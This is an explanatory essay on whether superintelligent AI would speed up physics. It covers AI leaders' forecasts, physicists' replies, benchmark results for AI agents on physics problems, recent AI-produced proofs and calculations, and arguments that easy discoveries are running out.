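# Reasons to doubt that superintelligence would speed up discovery in physics

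## What does it mean to speed up physics, and who expects AI to do it?

Physics is the study of matter, forces, space and time. Fundamental physics searches for the basic laws. The rest of physics, which is larger, works out what the known laws imply for things like metals, plasmas and stars. Since 2024, leading figures at the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have forecast that AI will soon transform fundamental physics, or even complete it. Whether they are right depends partly on how capable AI becomes and partly on what holds physics back today, which physicists disagree about.

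The boldest forecasts concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in every kind of intellectual work. No such system is known to exist yet. Physicists now have AI agents, which are language models with tools such as code, search and files that let them carry out a task over many steps. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett et al., 2026), a white paper by more than eighty particle theorists, describes several roles for such agents. An agent can be a research assistant whose human operators guide it and check its work. It can take over complex but predictable jobs, such as running simulations, with little supervision. It can also work on open research problems by itself, though the theorists think this use will still need a great deal of experimentation.

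### The theories and the work

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. It covers the orbits of planets, black holes and the expansion of the universe. Quantum mechanics covers matter and light at the scale of atoms and below, where physicists can usually predict only the probability of each outcome. Engineers need quantum mechanics to design transistors and general relativity to keep GPS positions accurate.

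The Standard Model is the tested quantum theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. Its equations date from the 1970s and govern 25 elementary particles (Wolchover 2026, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*). Physicists found the last of these, the Higgs boson, in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that smashes protons together. They have found no other elementary particles there. Yet the Standard Model is incomplete. It has no particle that could make up dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, and it does not explain why the universe holds so much more matter than antimatter. It also leaves out gravity. Experiments have not confirmed any theory of quantum gravity, which would make gravity and quantum mechanics consistent at all energies.

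Physicists divide their work into theory, calculation and experiment. In particle physics, theorists propose equations. Physicists then calculate what the equations imply, such as how often a collision between two protons should produce a pair of top quarks. Experimenters count how often this happens, and a mismatch with the calculation may be a sign of an unknown particle. Theorists also suggest which experiments are worth building and write much of the software that experimenters use to simulate them.

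These activities need very different resources. A large experimental collaboration has about a thousand people, according to Fleming and colleagues, because no small group can build and run a frontier detector. A well-funded theory group may have one professor, one postdoctoral researcher and a few students. Theory mostly needs thinking time, which AI might supply directly. Experiments also need tunnels, magnets and years of operation.

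### Four meanings of "faster"

"Faster physics" can mean that physicists publish more papers, calculate more quickly, confirm more discoveries, or develop new theoretical frameworks (sets of basic principles, such as general relativity). One of these can speed up without the others.

Papers are the easiest output to increase. In *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics*, a summary of a discussion among physicists who use AI, Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) record the worry that AI may mass-produce papers until humans can no longer read or review them. As an early sign, they mention that a large preprint server tightened its rules for computer science review articles and position papers after an influx of machine-written ones. A review article may be useful, but it need not contain any new calculations. Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, says in Quanta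 Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* that physicists who cannot validate a model's output are "just adding noise to the system".

Demers is not an AI enthusiast and has never typed a prompt into Claude or ChatGPT, but she also says that the newest language models are "massively speeding up calculations" in theoretical particle physics. In some fields, people mostly want faster calculations. Physicists who study solids, for example, have long known the quantum equation that electrons obey. Their grand challenge, as Thais and colleagues point out, is to solve it efficiently on a computer, and many of them will accept a method even if they can't follow how it works.

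In the search for new laws, better calculation leads less directly to discovery. AI at the LHC now sorts collision debris more accurately than algorithms people wrote by hand, which lets experimenters measure the rates of different processes more exactly. Wolchover reports that so far, the more accurate the statistics become, the better they match the Standard Model. A precise match is useful because it can rule out rival theories, but better analysis can reveal a new particle only if the collisions have left some trace of one.

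A confirmed discovery does not always bring a new framework, either. The Higgs boson was one of the great discoveries of the century so far, but physicists kept the equations they had been using since the 1970s.

A new idea can also fail to lead to a discovery. In 1981 the theorist Edward Witten proposed an answer to the "hierarchy problem", the puzzle of why the mass of the Higgs boson is so far below the energies at which quantum gravity should matter. His answer required extra particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs. Physicists waited about thirty years for a machine that should have been able to make them, at a cost of billions of euros. The particles did not appear, which nobody could have learned from the quality of Witten's reasoning.

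### The forecasts

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the most sweeping predictions. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) describes a September 2024 blog post in which Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible within that time. Three thousand days from then is December 2032. The post also listed the discovery of all of physics among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace.

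In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post from June 2025, Altman imagined that by 2035 humanity might go from "solving high-energy physics one year" to starting to colonise space the next. High-energy physics is another name for particle physics. Altman argues that intelligence and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress, so a world with plenty of both (and good government) could in theory have anything else. He also argues that if AI can do ten years of research in one year, or in a month, progress will speed up accordingly.

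In a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch on 24 September 2025, Altman suggested that language models might solve quantum gravity in just a few years, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. He proposed a test of general intelligence in which a future GPT-8 would have to solve quantum gravity, then explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing. Passing the test would be convincing evidence of the model's intelligence, but physicists would still need something to measure to learn whether the theory describes nature correctly.

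Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist until 2019. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk for an audience at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, Kaplan (2024) called it plausible that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. By January 2026 Kaplan had a more specific forecast, telling Wolchover there was about a 50% chance that within two or three years AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists and write papers as good as those of Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed (Kaplan's doctoral supervisor) with little human help. That period ends between January 2028 and January 2029, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Kaplan also thought it rather pointless to make ten-year plans for particle physics, since AI would be building the colliders by then.

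In *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a reply to Kaplan on a physics blog, 4gravitons accepts Kaplan's claim about the technology for the sake of argument but disputes the consequences. Universities want to hire people who can win grants, and they pay for staff and equipment out of separate budgets, so a machine that wrote papers as good as Witten's would not directly eliminate anyone's job. Physicists might hand most of their own work to AI, but they would do so one subfield at a time, and some subfields would forbid it.

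4gravitons also makes an argument about physics, which matters more here than its points about jobs. The author does not expect AI to produce an "obviously successful" theory of fundamental physics. This is a high standard, since people would have to use the theory every day to make things work, as they use quantum mechanics in transistors. A theory deeper than the Standard Model would make a difference only at very high energies or when dealing with things like black holes, and no present technology comes near either. One commenter replied that a deeper theory might predict the constants of the Standard Model, which physicists can now only measure, and that this would be an intellectual revolution even if it led to no technology. 4gravitons allows that a theory can be well confirmed without being used every day. So the argument gives more reason to doubt that quantum gravity would quickly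 lead to inventions than to doubt that it can be understood.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been more careful. In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that questions about time, gravity and their relation to the quantum world first drew him to AI. But for the next decade or so, he expects AI to be a tool that might make scientists ten or a hundred times more efficient, while people still come up with the conjectures. He thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. To test whether AI can do this, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. He said that AI systems at the time of the conversation clearly could not.

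By October 2026 Hassabis had shortened his timetable and expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He wanted to use it first on physics, alongside human scientists, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. He therefore hopes that human-level AI can help with the next level of physics.

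Some physicists outside the AI companies are hopeful too. Physics World reported that Matthew Schwartz, a theorist at Harvard, told young researchers at an American Physical Society meeting that AI's role in physics is inevitable. Adam Falkowski, a particle physicist in Paris, predicted in 2012 that his field would slowly die out, and he remains very sceptical about new colliders, but he told Wolchover that machine learning might bring very fast progress in the mathematics of particle interactions.

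These forecasts differ more than they seem to. Hassabis imagines scientists working a hundred times more efficiently with human conjectures, which mainly means faster calculation and analysis. Kaplan's prediction is about very good papers. Altman talks of solving high-energy physics, which would require a new framework and, to count as solved, experiments that confirm it.

### The reply from the Kavli Institute

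More than twenty physicists discussed claims of this kind on 11 December 2025 at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, California. They were attending a programme on generative AI in physics, and all of them worked on using AI in research. In the summary by Thais and colleagues, the physicists call the claim that AI will have "solved" physics in some number of years ill-defined. They argue that physics is a process of making new testable predictions, which does not stop when someone has explained a particular observation. They compare AI to the pocket calculator, which did not solve mathematics. They add that progress in physics today is generally limited by the work of designing, building and running the large experiments and observing campaigns that test ideas and predictions, not by the ideas and predictions themselves.

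The complaint about the word "solved" is fair, but an optimist can answer it by forecasting something specific, such as a theory of quantum gravity that predicts a number nobody has yet measured. The point about experiments is harder to answer because it contradicts Altman's premise. If apparatus is the limit, abundant intelligence helps only by getting apparatus built and running sooner. The physicists at the Kavli Institute thought it was unclear whether AI would do much of that, although they noted that it already helps tune accelerators and design experiments.

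Still, their view is the informed opinion of one group, and they offered no figures on how long physicists wait for ideas and how long for equipment. Other physicists see a shortage of ideas. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN who doubts Kaplan's forecast and thinks AI is making people worse at physics, told Wolchover that the field needs humans to think of new solutions to the hierarchy problem. If she is right that the field needs new solutions, a machine that could supply them would be useful, whatever the faults of present chatbots.

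This dispute raises three independent doubts. The easy discoveries in physics may be running out, so that each new one takes more effort than the last, however clever the researcher. The conflict between general relativity and quantum mechanics may be beyond any feasible test, because quantum effects of gravity should become strong only near the Planck scale, an energy of about 10^19 GeV, roughly a million billion times that of a collision at the LHC. Physics may also have reached an empirical bottleneck, where progress depends on new measurements rather than new ideas or calculations.

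## What can AI do in physics now, and what has it not done?

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents could do most of the calculations that theoretical physicists know how to set up. They had also proved a theorem and finished a calculation that specialists had been unable to complete, but they had not found a new law of nature. Either calculation was never the main obstacle to progress in physics, or agents still lack some other ability needed for discovery, which they may soon acquire.

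### Fifty unpublished problems

The best evidence on calculation comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test published in October. Language models train on much of the internet, so a fair test needs problems whose answers nobody has posted there. The project began in the spring of 2026, when Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong, but came closer than Raju expected (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

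Raju and colleagues then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply. Each had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors searched their notes for results they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors changed the set-up in one of their recent papers and redid the calculation. The organisers did not want important open problems, and advised contributors who had solved one to publish the result directly.

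The 50 problems cover topics ranging from bacterial viruses and airflow over a plate to black holes. Seven concern quantum field theory (the framework behind the Standard Model), six concern gravitation and cosmology, and two concern particle physics. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, and an expert in a related speciality would need much longer.

Two correct formulas for the same problem can look different, which makes them awkward to mark by computer, so the organisers turned each problem into one with a numerical answer. For example, one contributor had asked how often axions (hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter) would turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added values for the axion's mass and speed and for the properties of the solid, and asked for the rates.

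Five agents tried every problem without human hints, once with web search and once without. They could write and run code both times. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two open-weight models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) | Total cost with web search |
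|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

Astra's answers cost about $2.33 each. Many of the problems rely on detailed formulas from the literature, but most agents did almost as well without the web, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. GLM did better offline, mainly because with web access it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems.

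Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers disagreed with the contributors' solutions. The contributors rechecked their work and found subtle errors, and their corrected answers matched Astra's. The organisers apparently found these errors by following up disagreements, so they could have missed a mistake that Astra and a contributor had both made. Such shared mistakes should be rare because the answers are so hard to guess.

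No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The contributor's equation includes fractional derivatives and a time delay, which Chandra and colleagues admit stretches the meaning of "differential equation". They kept the problem because physicists sometimes have to work backwards from imprecise data to the process behind them. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation had both features but did not find the right numbers. One rather unfair problem is weak evidence, but it is the only one of the 50 that Chandra and colleagues single out as this kind of inverse problem.

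Each agent ran only once under each condition, and the same model can give different answers on different runs, so the three-problem gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is too small to rank them with confidence. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked to the companies. Neither caveat is large enough to change the main finding that the best agents can now match world experts at well-defined calculations, in far more specialities than any one person could master.

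### One problem, step by step

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that a physicist can solve them by using known techniques to extend a known result. One is to find the "Page time" of a black hole in a simplified model of the universe.

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should slowly give off radiation. The entropy of this radiation here measures how strongly the radiation is entangled with the black hole. The entropy grows at first, but it cannot grow forever if the radiation carries information out of the black hole. In this model, the Page time is when the entropy stops growing.

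The model has four dimensions and two boundaries, called branes, each at an angle of π/10 from the vertical. It is useful because theorists can read the entropy off its geometry. They compare two surfaces. One passes through the black hole's horizon, and its area A₁(t) grows with time. The other ends on a brane, and its area A₂ stays constant. The entropy depends on whichever area is smaller:

S(t) = min{A₁(t), A₂} / 4G

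Here G is the strength of gravity, in units that set the other constants to one. The entropy follows A₁ until the two areas are equal, so the Page time is the time t when A₁(t) = A₂.

To find it, a physicist would first look up an earlier paper, co-written by Raju, that solved a similar problem in five dimensions, and then rewrite its equations for four. Nobody can solve the new equations with pen and paper, and a standard computer routine fails because some terms become infinite at the ends of the range. The physicist would work out an approximate solution near each end and connect the ends by "shooting", which means guessing a starting value, following the equations across, seeing how far the result misses and adjusting the guess. The solution gives the two areas, and then the time.

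Raju needed about a day for this, working with the old calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, only a few other experts knew both the physics and the numerical methods, and that those experts would have needed several days. Astra and Opus 5.5 solved the problem both with and without web search. With web search, Gemini and GLM found the earlier paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces.

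Supervisors used to give exercises like this to new graduate students, and researchers sometimes turn them into modest papers. The answer is new, strictly speaking, but a physicist had already decided the Page time was worth calculating and invented the method.

### A proof about the strong force

AI has also produced results that physicists had wanted for years. The most famous concerns Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954. The Standard Model uses it to describe the particles that carry forces, such as gluons, which carry the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Particles of light pass through each other almost without effect, but gluons pull on each other, which makes the theory very hard to solve.

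Physicists have used Yang-Mills theory successfully for decades. One method is to replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, calculate on a supercomputer, and repeat with finer grids. The answers appear to converge as the spacing shrinks. But nobody had proved that a well-defined four-dimensional theory remains when the spacing reaches zero. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) describes this as a longstanding problem in mathematical physics.

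On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof about "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of experts, who withheld it while checking it. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

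A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind. The committee, five experts chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, checked the definitions. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones. By 25 November they had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

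The committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. Poor attribution makes it harder to tell which ideas in the proof are new, and therefore harder to judge whether AI can have deep new ideas.

The proof is a major advance for mathematics but changes much less for physics. Grid calculations had already given masses for particles such as the proton that agree with experiment, and the proof does not alter those results. It confirms that one important ingredient of the Standard Model makes sense down to arbitrarily short distances, but most physicists already believed this.

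KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* also mentions further claims by OpenAI, about the existence of quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force, with quarks) and "completions" of the Standard Model. The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November but had not yet assessed it.

Chandra and colleagues list two other AI results on the border between mathematics and physics. One is a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can break down after a finite time. This solved a Millennium Prize problem. The other result settled an old conjecture about percolation, a model of how connected clusters form in a random network. Both concern equations or models that physicists already had.

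### The nine-loop calculation

Claude's best-known contribution to physics began as a challenge from Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who writes the 4gravitons blog. He had heard well-informed people say that superintelligence was a few years away, and equally well-informed people say that language models were close to their limits. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, he explains that he wanted to see a model make progress on something he knew to be hard because he had tried something similar. He also wanted the difficulty to lie in the computation, because it is hard to judge how difficult an idea is to find until someone finds it. Experts already knew in principle how to do the nine-loop calculation.

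The problem concerns a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to work out how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They usually calculate it as a series of ever smaller corrections, called loops. The work grows exponentially with each loop, and most calculations stop at two or three. Lance Dixon, a physicist at Stanford and the SLAC laboratory, and his collaborators had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023 for six-particle collisions in a simplified relative of Yang–Mills theory.

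In August 2026, von Hippel suggested a nine-loop scattering amplitude calculation as one of several possible challenges, provided that an ordinary academic could afford the computing. By the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic had told him that Claude had done it. According to 张 (2026), *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the physicists described the problem in a single sentence to Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, and then only asked for a progress report every few hours.

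Claude used the "bootstrap" method that Dixon and others had developed. The method starts with all the mathematical functions that could be the answer and uses physical principles to eliminate them until one remains, which avoids adding up every possible way the particles could interact. Claude did the calculation by two independent routes over several days, and the results agreed on all 100,000-plus non-zero coefficients. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Dixon then verified the answer independently.

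This was a real research result, and an agent obtained it with almost no supervision. It is closer to physicists' everyday work than the Yang–Mills proof, because theorists use amplitudes all the time. But the simplified theory does not describe our universe, so no collider can test the answer. Physicists study it mainly to develop methods for use on realistic theories. The new amplitude gives them one more exact result in which to look for patterns, and the calculation shows that agents can reliably carry out very long derivations. An editor commenting on 张's report points out that Claude worked within an existing framework and found no new physics.

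### From calculations to whole projects

In both cases, someone had stated the goal precisely. Researchers usually begin with a vaguer question and have to decide what to calculate, which approximations to trust and when the evidence is good enough. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this larger job.

The 56 tasks come from 42 physicists, who based them on their own projects in theory, computation and experiment. Every project had taken at least two weeks of work, and the average was about 270 days from start to finish. An AI agent receives the sort of instructions a professor might give at the start of a project, with data where necessary but no method. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, make a plan, do the work and write a paper. It passes if its numbers are correct and its paper meets every requirement the task's author considered essential. A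 second AI agent marks the paper.

You et al. tested 22 models three times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27%). GPT-6 Astra passed 23% at its highest setting. These are nearly the same agents that solved more than 90% of the problems in *TheoPhysEval*. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 46% of its attempts, so many of the failures came from the paper or the reasoning behind it.

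Strict marking partly explains the low scores. You et al. checked by hand all 168 attempts Astra made at a slightly lower setting and found that nine had been failed unfairly. Correcting these raised the pass rate from 15% to 20%. The physicists' own papers scored 96% on the same criteria, so the standard is achievable, though it helped that the physicists had written many of the criteria themselves.

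Few of Astra's failed attempts contained mistakes about physics. In 48% of the failures, the reasoning was not rigorous enough. A typical fault was checking a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the error. In 34%, the agent lacked what You and colleagues call physical intuition. It might understand every source of error in an experiment without seeing which one mattered most, or keep adjusting the wrong setting when a program failed.

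*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with somewhat older models. Its 50 tasks mostly concern how matter responds to intense or extremely short pulses of light. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the seven models tested, met 86% of the requirements for setting up a problem correctly but only 53% of those for explaining the mechanism behind the result. It fully answered the research question in 33% of its attempts, and in all three attempts on only 18% of the tasks.

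### Why have agents not made a breakthrough?

Chandra and colleagues say that autonomous agents have not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their explanation is that agents are good at calculation, which comes late in the process. Physicists first have to construct theories of the physical world, which is the field's main aim, then ask the right questions about a theory and turn those questions into definite calculations.

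Chandra and colleagues think that agents are weak at two of the earlier steps, changing direction and judging which problems are interesting. A good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for an easier one that is just as interesting, and in their experience agents are not good at this. Physicists broadly agree about which problems are interesting, with plenty of exceptions, but when the group asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find dull. The group could not measure either weakness, and allows that other physicists may have had different experiences.

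Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard theorist who told young physicists that AI's role in their field was inevitable, has reported something similar. He is enthusiastic about AI and was writing for Anthropic's website, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. He had built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, around problems that suited Claude. Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. According to the summary of *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz 2026), these connections were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". Schwartz then worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

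Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, make a broader argument, which they base on the kinds of discovery AI has made so far. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

- **New solutions or capabilities.** People's examples include transistors and antennas. AI's include predictions of the weather and of the shapes of proteins.
- **New equations or laws.** People found Kepler's laws and the Standard Model. AI has found a formula for how concentrated dark matter is, based on the distribution of nearby cosmic structures.
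- **New mathematical frameworks.** People invented calculus and field theory. For AI, Shalyt and colleagues put only a question mark.

Shalyt and colleagues also think AI is moving in the wrong direction. People first predicted eclipses from repeating patterns, then found equations that fitted the data, and later found principles that explained the equations. Early AI systems for physics searched for explicit equations, but the most successful recent ones, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without offering a clear theory. Shalyt and colleagues warn that if this trend continues, AI may struggle to propose a serious candidate for quantum gravity. Prediction from large datasets works best where data are plentiful, while new frameworks have often come from fields where data were scarce or misunderstood.

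The trend already looks doubtful. Shalyt and colleagues published their article in July 2026, and the nine-loop calculation and the Yang–Mills proof followed within about three months. Both consist of explicit mathematics that people can inspect, and neither came from a system built only to predict data. But neither introduces a new framework. The nine-loop amplitude is a new solution within an existing theory, and the proof puts an existing theory on firm foundations, though its methods may yet lead to something larger.

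The question mark is also weaker evidence than it looks. People took centuries to produce a short list of new frameworks, so it would be surprising if AI had added one in the few years it has been useful for research. A very important discovery also need not be a new framework. Shalyt and colleagues count the Standard Model as a new equation or law, so an AI might find its successor without inventing a new framework.

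The speed of recent progress is a better reason to be careful about predicting the future. In March 2026, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) described a calculation in particle theory that Claude Opus 4.5 did under Schwartz's supervision. It took two weeks instead of the usual year, but it also took more than 110 drafts. By the end of August, Claude needed only a single sentence to start the nine-loop calculation. In September, Raju showed early results in which the best models solved about 60% of the unpublished problems. A few weeks later, Astra had solved all but one.

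Scores for whole projects are rising too. In *FrontierPhysics*, Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5% of its attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 27%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7% and its GPT-6 Astra passed 23%. If this continues, agents may soon be able to complete most projects that a physicist can describe to them. That would remove part of Chandra and colleagues' explanation, since projects normally involve changing direction.

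It would be weaker evidence about taste, because in both of these tests a physicist had already chosen the question. Nobody has a good test of whether an agent can recognise an important problem before other people do. Hassabis's idea of training a system only on what people knew in 1910 would come closer to one. Until an agent passes such a test, it is reasonable to say that current agents depend on people for direction, but not that they always will.

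### More papers, and perhaps slower progress

Physicists already use AI in their research, even though agents have not yet acquired taste. Edward Witten, whose papers Kaplan used as a standard for future AI, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Kagan-Kans reports that Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches, and that Andreas Karch, a theorist in Texas, keeps agents running almost 24 hours a day. Kagan-Kans says that faster calculation has already led to "an explosion of new papers".

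Publishing more papers does not necessarily lead to more progress. In *Could AI Slow Science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that long before language models, scientists were publishing more and more without a matching rise in important discoveries. They compare the use of AI to produce more research to adding lanes to a motorway when the traffic jam is at a toll booth. AI could even slow progress if researchers have to spend more time sorting through papers, or if better tools make it easier to keep patching a theory that they ought to replace.

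The Yang–Mills proof is a small example of how human review can slow progress. Five distinguished physicists and mathematicians needed about a month to work out what one machine-written proof had shown, even though a computer had already checked its logic. They have since received several other submissions on the same subject and, as Douglas and colleagues put it, "cannot promise to review each one".

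AI can also help with checking. Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in *TheoPhysEval*, now sends Astra one of his old papers each day to look for mistakes, and it comments on almost all of them. If other physicists do the same, the literature may become more reliable even as it grows. They will still have to decide which new papers are worth their time, and agents have so far helped less with that.

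## Are the easy discoveries in physics running out?

Physicists may already have made most of the easy discoveries. If so, even a superintelligence might speed up physics only briefly. On this argument, physicists can reach only a limited number of further results with their current data, instruments and methods. They usually make the easiest discoveries first, so the remaining ones take more work. A superintelligence would make those far faster than people could, but it would then have to wait for new instruments and data before it could make more.

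Someone who accepts this argument can still expect a spectacular few years, but not that the pace would last.

### A worked example

Suppose physicists could reach 1,000 more results with the instruments and data they already have. New instruments and data make 10 more reachable each year, and physicists can obtain 20 a year. (These numbers are invented, and the example treats all results as equally hard.) The backlog shrinks by 10 a year, so it lasts a century.

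If a superintelligence with 100 times the physicists' capacity replaced them, it could obtain 2,000 results a year. The backlog would then shrink by 1,990 a year and run out in about six months. After that, output would fall to 10 a year, half the physicists' rate.

The thousandth result arrives after six months instead of fifty years. After ten years the superintelligence has obtained 1,100 results, while the physicists would have obtained 200. But after a century both totals are 2,000. In this version of the example, a superintelligence makes discoveries earlier, often by decades, but does not make more of them in the long run.

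The example so far doesn't account for how discoveries lead to other discoveries. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a collection of separate laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. As Djajadikerta explains in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, these equations implied the existence of waves that nobody had yet detected and that later became the basis for radio.

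To include this effect, let r be the average number of new reachable results that each solved result opens up. If C is the number of results that researchers can obtain in a year, then the backlog changes each year by

10 + rC − C

If the backlog runs out, output settles at 10 / (1 − r) results a year, because the 10 results from new instruments each year lead to 10r more, which lead to another 10r², and so on.

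| New results opened by each solved one (r) | Backlog with human physicists | Time a superintelligence takes to clear it | Superintelligence's yearly output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gone in 100 years | 6 months | 10 |
| 0.5 | Stays at 1,000 | 1 year | 20 |
| 0.9 | Grows | 5 years | 100 |
| 0.99 | Grows | 100 years | 1,000 |
| 1 | Grows | Never clears it | 2,000 throughout |

When r is 0.5, the 20 results that human physicists produce each year open up 10 more, and new instruments supply another 10, so the physicists see no sign of depletion. A superintelligence would use up the same backlog in a year. Steady progress by people therefore doesn't guarantee that the backlog would last with a much faster researcher. When r is 1 or more, the backlog never runs out, and the depletion argument fails.

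Nobody has measured r for physics, and it has probably changed over time. It also includes only results that researchers can reach immediately. If a discovery raises a question that needs a new telescope, researchers can't answer it until the telescope is built.

The size of the backlog also depends on the researcher. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares ideas to oil. Better technology has kept bringing new oil reserves within reach, despite worries since the middle of the twentieth century that production would soon peak. A superintelligence might likewise see results in existing data that no person would ever find. If this made the backlog ten times larger, it would last about five years instead of six months, even with r at zero.

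### Is discovery getting harder?

The best-known evidence comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity, which they define as the rate at which something improves divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept this up for nearly half a century, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields.

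Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole US economy, including new products, because old products may always become harder to improve while inventors move on to new ones. Works in Progress gives the example of music, where progressive rock no longer produces as much that is new as it did in the 1970s, but newer genres do. Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the growth of economic productivity fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41.

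These figures depend on treating equal percentage improvements as equal amounts of progress, so going from a billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from a thousand to two thousand. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why this should be the benchmark, and Bloom and colleagues themselves say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

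Their findings can support either side of the argument about AI. Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry kept adding researchers, and AI could add many more. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so much. On that view, a huge increase in research would make new ideas harder to find sooner than they otherwise would be.

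None of this measures physics directly. In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to do so with a survey, which UnHerd describes. They showed 93 physicists from leading departments pairs of discoveries that had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and asked which discovery in each pair was more important. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs in total. From these judgments, Collison and Nielsen estimated how likely a discovery from each decade was to be judged more important than one from another decade.

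The physicists gave the highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape. Paul Dirac, one of its founders, recalled a time when "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries". The ratings were high again for the 1960s and then declined. Clancy notes in *Science is getting harder* that chemists and medical researchers, by contrast, rated discoveries in their own fields from the second half of the twentieth century above those from the first.

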